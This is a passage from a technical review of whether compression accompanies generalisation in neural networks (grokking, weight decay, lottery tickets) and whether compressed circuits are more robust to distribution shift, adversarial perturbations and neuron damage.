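A bound on a compressed network's error applies to the original only to the extent that the two give the same answers. If the compressed network is wrong on at most 10% of new inputs, and the original gives a different answer on 1% of them, then the original is wrong on at most 11%. Researchers would have to measure that disagreement on new inputs. The rounded LLaMA models closely resemble the originals, but the compressed GPT-2 was trained separately, so its bound provides no guarantee for the ordinary GPT-2.

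A short description and a low training loss imply good performance on new examples, but a long description doesn't imply poor performance. A bound also doesn't require networks to get simpler during training. The penalty depends mainly on $C/m$, so a language model's description can grow without weakening the bound if the amount of text grows at least as fast.

Bounds of this kind assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. The model that learned to combine facts had a compact general circuit, but it still failed on facts it had never seen in any combination.

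As Lotfi and colleagues compressed models more heavily, the models lost memorised facts sooner than the ability to recognise structured patterns. This fits the idea that the compressible part of a model is the part that generalises.

### Grokking without weight decay

Researchers can test whether networks need compression to generalise by removing the pressure that produces it, such as weight decay. In many setups, the networks then fail to generalise. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) reports that across four families of tasks, all 24 runs with weight decay grokked and none of the 24 without it did. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports the same split for networks trained with standard gradients and Adam. Every run with weight decay that fit the training data generalised, but no run without it generalised within 15,000 epochs.

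These failures show only that the networks didn't generalise in the time allowed. Boursier and colleagues note that without weight decay, generalisation tends to come much later and less sharply. A few networks that generalise without weight decay are therefore enough to refute the claim that it is necessary, however many other runs fail.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained one two-layer network on modular arithmetic and another on a polynomial, both without weight decay. Both networks generalised late, while their weight norms rose.

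Their explanation starts from an approximation that holds while the weights $w$ stay near their starting values $w_0$:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

In this "lazy" phase, the network fits the training data by recombining the features it started with. Multiplying its output by a large constant $\alpha$ prolongs the phase. If $\alpha$ is 100, changing the output by 1 requires a change of only 0.01 before the multiplication, so the weights hardly need to move. The network generalises later, when its features change in a "rich" phase.

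For the polynomial, the target is half the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. With $D$ input dimensions, a network with fixed features needs on the order of $D^2$ examples to learn it, but one that can change its features needs only about $D$. Between these amounts, the network can fit the data early but generalises only once its features have changed. As the theory predicts, raising $\alpha$ lengthened the delay before generalisation, and lowering it removed grokking.

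*Two Speeds of Learning* disputes part of this account. In its experiments, the representation was improving slowly before test accuracy rose, while the final layer fitted the training data faster. This changes the explanation for the delay, but not the fact that the norm rose.

A network can still compress in some ways while its norm rises. In the polynomial task, the weights start out spread evenly over all input directions and then align with the one that matters, so the network ends up using fewer directions with larger weights. Yunis similarly found that a network trained without weight decay on 90% of the sums lost rank as it generalised.

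### Rewarding large weights

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, pushed the norm up deliberately. A three-layer network learned to classify 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with a modified loss that rewarded large weights:

$$L' = L - \delta\sum w^2$$

At $\delta = 2\times10^{-10}$, the network still generalised late even though the norm kept rising. This is evidence that grokking does not require a falling norm. It does not show that grokking can happen without weight decay, because the experiment used a weight decay of 0.01.

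Golechha argues that other measures track generalisation better, including one called absolute weight entropy:

$$H = -\sum |w|\log|w|$$

The entropy of the weights fell sharply as the network generalised, both with and without the reward for large weights. Golechha takes the fall as a sign that the weights had become more concentrated, but uniform scaling can also cause it. Ten weights of 0.37 have an entropy of 3.7. If they all shrink to 0.1, the entropy falls to 2.3, and if they all grow to 1, it falls to 0, although the weights are no more concentrated in either case.

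The digit task may be a poor example of grokking because the network starts with weights eight times their usual size. *Two Speeds of Learning* finds that in this type of setup, the network's representation gets worse early in training, so the late improvement is partly a recovery from damage that the setup caused. The modular arithmetic result of Kumar and colleagues doesn't have this weakness.

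### When generalisation causes the shrinking

A model simple enough to solve mathematically shows how the memorising part of a network can shrink without weight decay. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, give each input one weak feature that always reveals the right answer, along with many random features that reveal nothing. The model computes

$$f(x) = uv\,x_1 + w\cdot z$$

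where $x_1$ is the useful feature, $z$ contains the random ones, and $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the weights. The model learns to use the random features quickly, because they are much larger. If there are fewer of them than training examples, they can't fit every answer exactly, and the remaining error slowly strengthens the useful feature.

As the useful feature accounts for more of each answer, less error remains for the random features to fit, so their weights shrink. Here, learning the general rule causes the compression. If the random features outnumber the training examples, they can fit the training data perfectly, and the model does no better than chance on new inputs.

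Weight decay can even prevent this model from generalising. With 400 examples, 360 random features and a useful feature of size 0.01, the model generalised without weight decay, but a weight decay of 0.001 stopped it from learning the useful feature.

### The right subnetwork or a smaller norm

Generalisation might depend more on which weights a network uses than on how large they are. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* tests this with "grokked tickets". To make one, the researchers train a network until it generalises, delete its smallest weights and return the rest to their starting values. They then train this reduced network again. On addition modulo 67, its test accuracy rose almost as soon as its training accuracy. Tickets taken before the original network had generalised never fully generalised.

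Full networks with the same starting norm didn't match this speed. Sparsity alone wasn't enough either, since networks reduced to the same size by three standard methods for choosing weights before training did worse than the full network. The benefit therefore came from keeping particular weights.

These controls don't show how an ordinary network finds the right weights. The tickets come from networks that have already solved the task, so the choice of weights contains part of the solution. A further experiment avoids this by starting from networks that had only memorised. It compares ordinary training with weight decay to a method that learns which weights to delete and leaves the others unchanged:

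| Test accuracy after | 600 epochs | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 53% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting weights only | 68% | 80% | 84% | 92% |
| Both | 82% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

Deleting weights alone produced most of the improvement, though ordinary training overtook it by epoch 1,000. The memorising network may already have contained most of a general solution, hidden by other weights. Or the deletion method may have created the solution, since it can find working subnetworks even among random weights. Deleting weights also lowers the norm, so unlike the ticket controls, this test can't separate the effects of norm and structure.

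### Removing weight decay after a network has generalised

Xu tested separately whether a network finds a solution and whether it keeps it. A two-layer transformer learned to track how deeply brackets are nested at each point in a sequence. It trained on 50 sequences and, with a weight decay of 1, generalised after 600 to 1,400 steps. Its attention heads came to weight all earlier brackets almost equally, which gives the share that are opening brackets, and that share determines the depth.

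Xu then continued training from a network that had generalised, at four strengths of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Test accuracy | Parameter norm | Fit of a linear readout of depth ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.973 | 40.4 | 0.987 |
| 0.5 | 0.972 | 17.7 | 0.898 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.982 | 15.3 | 0.851 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 14.3 | 0.709 |

With weight decay removed, the norm ended more than 2.5 times as high as with the original setting, but accuracy was only 0.9 percentage points lower. Networks trained without weight decay from the start never generalised. In this setup, weight decay was therefore important for finding the solution but not for keeping it, at least while the experiment lasted.

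The last column shows a side effect of compression. With more weight decay, a linear formula recovered the depth from the network's activations less accurately, while a small neural network recovered it equally well in every case. The activations still contained the depth, but in a less direct form, so a network with a smaller norm isn't necessarily easier to interpret.

This is a small study by one author. It reports using three seeds but also six runs per condition on each task, and these numbers don't match. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be noise. Xu measured the norm rather than the size of the circuit, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the circuit grew when weight decay stopped.

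### Pruning the neurons that memorise

*To grok or not to grok* provides evidence that generalisation doesn't require clean-up. It shows that a network can do well on new inputs while it still contains a working circuit for memorising wrong answers. In the main pruning experiment, a network with 500 hidden neurons was trained without regularisation on half the sums modulo 97, and 35% of its training answers were random. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on both new sums and the training set, including the wrong answers.

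To separate the neurons, the researchers scored how close each one's weights were to a single wave. If $a_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$ in a set of weights, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_k a_k^4}{\left(\sum_k a_k^2\right)^2}$$

which is 1 for a single frequency and 0.1 for ten equally strong ones. As described earlier, the neurons with low scores held the memorised errors, and those with high scores produced the correct sums. Deleting the low-scoring neurons left accuracy on new sums high.

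Pruning couldn't improve that accuracy much, because it was already nearly perfect. The two circuits coexisted without harming the answers to new sums. In the networks that Liu and Lu trained, however, memorisation did hide the general rule.

With weight decay at a strength of 15, the networks stopped memorising the wrong answers and gave the correct sums instead, so accuracy was higher on new data than on the training set. At 20, a network first learned the rule, then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero, and it ended up guessing on both sets. The researchers saw this collapse only with adaptive optimisers such as Adam and certain activation functions, including the squaring function used here. Continued pressure towards smaller weights can therefore destroy a general solution as well as help a network find one.

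### Generalisation that collapses late in training

A network can also lose a general solution when nothing is shrinking its weights. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a network on 1,000 handwritten digits for ten million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around a million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They describe the fall as a return to chance, but random guessing among ten digits would be right 10% of the time. A transformer trained on modular addition also lost the ability to generalise.

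This differs from ungrokking because the training data never changed. The efficiency theory relies on weight decay, so it doesn't predict the collapse in the digit network either.

To look for a cause, Prakash and Martin shuffled the entries of each weight matrix. This destroys the arrangement of the weights but keeps their values, so the result should resemble a random matrix. When the collapse began, the shuffled matrices instead contained a few patterns far stronger than chance would produce, which suggests that the weights had unusual values, such as an average far from zero. In the unshuffled first layer of the digit network, the strongest pattern came to look like an 8, which Prakash and Martin interpret as the network memorising particular training images.

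With a weight decay of 0.01, the digit network's accuracy dropped only very slightly. Weight decay may therefore help a network keep its solution over very long training, although the bracket network kept its solution without it. The digit task uses the same oversized starting weights as Golechha's, so the collapse without weight decay may not be typical of other networks.

The collapse is also a reason not to treat sparsity as a sign of generalisation. The share of nearly inactive neurons in the digit network rose as the network learned to generalise, and mostly kept rising as it lost that ability.

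### A verdict on each claim

There is good evidence that compression accompanies generalisation in small networks trained with weight decay, but this isn't a general rule. Language models improve while their weights become harder to compress, and a circuit can keep shrinking after the behaviour it produces has stopped improving.

Compression predicts generalisation only in a limited sense. If a network fits its training data and has a short description, there is a mathematical guarantee about its error on new data, but that guarantee can't identify the better of two models or show when a network will start to generalise.

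Networks can reach a general solution without their weight norm falling, and some can do so without weight decay. The smallest possible circuit isn't necessary either, since the shortest-path network generalised well before its circuit reached minimum size. These counterexamples cover only the kinds of compression that researchers measured, so generalisation may still require another kind, such as using fewer directions.

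The claim that networks need compression to keep a general solution has the least evidence. One small experiment counts against it, but only over a limited period, and the late collapse suggests that some weight decay may help over much longer training. Neither experiment measured circuit size, so it remains untested whether a general solution survives when its circuit grows again.

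## Whether compressed circuits are more robust

A network that does well on new inputs from its training distribution can still fail on inputs from a different distribution. It can also fail on adversarial inputs, which contain small changes chosen to cause errors, or after internal damage, such as the loss of a few neurons.

A smaller circuit could be more or less robust. It has fewer parts that can respond to misleading cues or fail at random, but it may depend on a single cue, be very sensitive to changes in a few directions, or have no backup components.

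Most of the evidence comes from networks that researchers deliberately made smaller, either by pruning them after training (deleting weights or neurons) or by adding a penalty during training. Pruning can delete parts that a network still needs. When a circuit shrinks during ordinary training, as in the Pythia models, the rest of the network can adjust at the same time, so results from pruning may not apply.

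### Relying on the simplest cue

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn the simplest feature that predicts the answer. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tests this on data where several features each predict the label perfectly, including images that combine a handwritten digit with a photograph. After training, the researchers scrambled some features and measured how often the network still ranked a positive example above a negative one. The ranking stayed perfect when they scrambled all the complex features, but scrambling the simplest one reduced it to chance. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined this bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

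A network that relies on a simple cue fails if that cue stops working, even if its training data contained a more reliable one. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) adds that simplicity bias can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups' examples are more complex for the model than others'.

Pressure towards smaller weights doesn't always favour shortcuts. Among the one-layer bracket models described earlier, only those trained without weight decay used the first-symbol shortcut. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that high learning rates made networks both easier to compress and less dependent on misleading cues. The learning rate may have caused both effects separately, so the result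 doesn't show that compressibility made the networks more robust.

Pruning can change a network's answers without changing its overall accuracy. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) compares the most common label that a group of unpruned networks gives an image with the most common label from a group of pruned networks. An image is a "pruning identified exemplar" if the two labels differ. This comparison doesn't require the correct label. If pruning corrects the answers for 50 images and makes the answers for 50 others wrong, accuracy stays the same, but the comparison finds all 100.

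For language models, the most relevant results concern subject-verb agreement. The final circuit that Yao and colleagues built for Pythia-1B also worked when a relative clause separated the subject from the verb, with a sufficiency of 80–89%. Activations from one type of sentence could usually control the verb in another, which suggests the circuit doesn't depend on one sentence pattern. But there is no early circuit to compare it with, and the full model made slightly more errors with distracting nouns at the end of training than at step 2,000. Nobody has tested whether those errors are related to the circuit's shrinkage.

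### How concentrated weights help an attacker

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, explain how compressible weights can make a network easier to attack. A weight matrix is a sum of patterns with different strengths. Each pattern picks out one direction in the input and multiplies any change in that direction by the pattern's strength. An attacker who can make only a small change to the input can therefore aim it in the strongest pattern's direction.

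Suppose a matrix acts on 100 numbers and has a norm of 10, so the squares of its patterns' strengths add up to 100:

| Number of equally strong patterns | Strength of each | Largest possible size of a 0.1 change after this layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

An input in a random direction keeps roughly its original size on average in all three cases. Concentrating the weights therefore makes the attack larger relative to the input, even though the norm of the weights hasn't changed.

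Barsbey and colleagues prove an upper limit on the strongest pattern, $\lVert W\rVert_2$:

$$\lVert W\rVert_2 \le \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\,\lVert W\rVert_F$$

Here $\lVert W\rVert_F$ is the matrix's norm, $h$ is its width, and $k$ is the number of dominant patterns. The other patterns have a share $\epsilon$ of the total strength, and the weakest dominant pattern is a fraction $\beta$ weaker than the strongest. The upper limit rises as $k$ falls, but it can be loose. For the matrix with four patterns, it is 25, while the true value is 5. An upper limit also can't prove that concentration creates sensitivity, but a lower limit in the paper's appendix does. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the strongest pattern must have a strength of at least $\lVert W\rVert_F/\sqrt k$, which is exactly 5 for the same matrix.

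For a network that chooses between two answers, the limits for each layer combine into

$$F_{\text{adv}} \le F + \delta\,\hat L\,\lVert C\rVert$$

where $F$ is the ordinary loss, $F_{\text{adv}}$ the loss under attack, $\delta$ the size of the attack and $C$ the final layer's weights. $\hat L$ multiplies the limits for the earlier layers, with a reduction where their strongest directions don't line up. In tests on small networks, this bound was about ten times too high, but it closely tracked the damage that attacks did (a correlation of 0.947).

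### Experiments with compressible networks

The effect also appears in much larger image models. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Swin Transformer to recognise house numbers, with a penalty that concentrates the weights in fewer neurons. The attacks changed each pixel by less than 1% of the brightness range:

| Strength of penalty | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
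| 0 | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.01 | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 8.3% |

Compression barely reduced ordinary accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss of robustness. The pattern persisted when networks were trained on adversarial examples, although this training made them more robust overall. Concentrating the weights also made networks vulnerable to universal attacks, in which the same small change works on many images. Increasing the norm without concentrating the weights made networks easier to attack, but not with universal attacks.

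Some earlier papers found that sparsity improves robustness, while others found that the effect depends on the type and degree of sparsity. The type matters because an attacker who slightly changes every input can change a neuron's response in proportion to the sum of its absolute weights. A neuron with 100 weights of 0.1 has the same L2 norm as a neuron with one weight of 1, but its sum is ten times as large. Having fewer connections per neuron can therefore improve robustness, even though concentrating the weights in fewer neurons reduces it. Consistent with this, an L1 penalty on individual weights offset the harm from concentrating weights in fewer neurons, but not the harm from using fewer patterns.

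By this reasoning, the agreement circuits in Pythia and the circuits in weight-sparse transformers could differ in robustness even if equally small, because the agreement circuits came to rely on fewer neurons, while weight-sparse training limits each neuron's connections. This is speculative, because the theory concerns whole layers rather than circuits for one behaviour.

Barsbey and colleagues also found that a network trained to be compressible never performed as well as an unpruned ordinary network, but it withstood heavy pruning better. When they pruned an ordinary network and then fine-tuned it, its accuracy under attack fell much faster than its accuracy without an attack.

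One of their experiments used no sparsity penalty, so it is closer to natural shrinkage. At first, raising the learning rate made networks harder to attack, but this benefit quickly disappeared once the weights began to concentrate in fewer neurons.

### Interference between features

Interference from superposition is usually small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit it. Suppose 99 other features each affect one feature's reading with a strength of 0.1. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.05 can shift that reading by 0.05 directly and by another 0.495 through the other features.

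In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the link between superposition and robustness in small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could test only whether training against attacks reduced superposition, and they had to infer superposition from how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations.

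*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) finds that adversarial training reduces superposition when a task is demanding for the network's size. On simple tasks, the network may represent more features instead.

Ordinary weight decay can increase interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained image transformers with increasing weight decay. The number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in their activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between successful attacks and the interference between classes rose from 0.14 to 0.79. These figures don't measure how often attacks succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but don't claim it is the only cause.

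A shrinking circuit could reduce this interference if its remaining neurons specialise in one behaviour, or increase it if they also take on unrelated features.

### Circuit size after adversarial training

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) measured how training for robustness changes circuit size. Two copies of GPT-2 small were trained on the same billion tokens. For one copy, half the loss came from text whose token embeddings had been altered by an attack. After training, attacks raised this copy's loss by 0.36 and the ordinary copy's by 1.64. Both copies still got over 99% of indirect-object prompts right.

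Elimadi then searched for the smallest circuit at several levels of faithfulness, testing only certain numbers of edges:

| Faithfulness | Ordinary copy | Robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust copy's circuit was larger or smaller depending on the threshold, as in the invented example earlier. It was smaller at 90% and 95%, and this was also true with other attack strengths and a different collection of text. In the ordinary copy, the last part of the behaviour was spread over thousands of edges that the robust copy didn't need. Those edges may carry fragile features that robust training tends to remove. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports this loss of fragile features, but only in toy models.

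The experiment shows that training for robustness can shrink a circuit, at least by a strict test, but it doesn't show that shrinking a circuit makes a model robust. Training for robustness also made the copy worse at completing ranges of years.

### Robustness that develops during ordinary training

Networks can become more robust without training on attacks. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) describes "delayed robustness", in which a network becomes resistant to attacks long after it has learned to generalise. The explanation involves the boundaries at which neurons switch on or off. For a neuron with input weights $w$ and constant term $b$, the distance from an input $x$ to this boundary is

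$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Local complexity is the number of boundaries that cut through a small region around an input. When this number is low, a slight change to the input is less likely to switch neurons on or off.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that local complexity fell during the pretraining of Pythia models while accuracy under attack rose. The paper links both changes to a few activations that grow far larger than the rest. A very large number in $x$ can make $w\cdot x$ large and so move the input away from many boundaries at once.

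Setting the six largest activations in Pythia-160M to zero reduced the share of predictions that survived an attack from 6.6% to 1.0%, while zeroing six random activations reduced it only to 6.1%. Zeroing the largest activations also halved the model's ordinary accuracy, so the damage wasn't specific to robustness.

This is the best evidence that ordinary pretraining can make a language model simpler and more robust at the same time. But local complexity measures how the whole network responds near an input, and it can fall without any circuit losing a component.

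### Backups and damage

The spare heads mentioned earlier are an example of self-repair, in which other components compensate for one that fails. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes it from erasure, in which a later component always cancels an earlier one. Suppose the first component normally outputs 3:

| | Normal total | Total after ablating the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
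| Self-repair | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

In both cases, ablating the first component raises the second component's output by 3 and leaves the total unchanged. But the first component's contribution normally reaches the output only in self-repair. A circuit search can miss a backup that does nothing until the main component fails, so a circuit that is measured as small may have many backups or none.

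Dropout should encourage redundancy, as the modular addition experiments suggested. If dropout disables each neuron 20% of the time, information held by one neuron is missing in 20% of training steps, but information that any of three neurons can supply is missing in only 0.8%. Weight decay should discourage backups that are completely idle, so backups that last through long training with weight decay probably also do something useful on ordinary inputs.

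In the Pythia-410M run with seed 8, the set of neurons needed for half of the agreement behaviour shrank from 467 to 14. Suppose that each neuron in the set contributes equally and that random damage disables 1% of the model's neurons. If the set has 467 neurons, about five fail and the model loses about 0.5% of the behaviour. If it has 14, there is an 87% chance that none fails, but each failure removes about 3.6% of the behaviour. The average loss is the same, so the smaller set mainly makes the outcome less predictable. Deliberate damage is a bigger problem, because disabling those 14 neurons would remove about half of the behaviour.

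During the same run, the network also came to depend less on its leading attention head, so it may have become more vulnerable to losing a few neurons but less vulnerable to losing one head.

### Testing natural shrinkage

No known study tests whether the natural shrinkage of a circuit changes any of these kinds of robustness. The Pythia checkpoints would be a good place to start. Researchers could count the agreement neurons at each checkpoint, then test the model on unfamiliar types of sentence. They could also find the smallest change to the word embeddings that reverses the model's choice of verb, and disable neurons both at random and in order of importance.

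A correlation between circuit size and robustness wouldn't show that compression makes circuits more robust, because much else changes during training. A stronger experiment would copy a model at step 2,000, before most of the shrinkage, and continue training the copies on the same text. One copy would train normally, and another would train with a small penalty that stops a few neurons from dominating agreement. Dropout would be a poor substitute for the penalty, because it directly trains the network to tolerate damage.

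The copies would need similar accuracy and similar differences between the verbs' log probabilities, because a larger difference is harder to reverse whatever the circuit's size. If only the normal copy's circuit shrank, any remaining difference in robustness would be much easier to attribute to the shrinkage.
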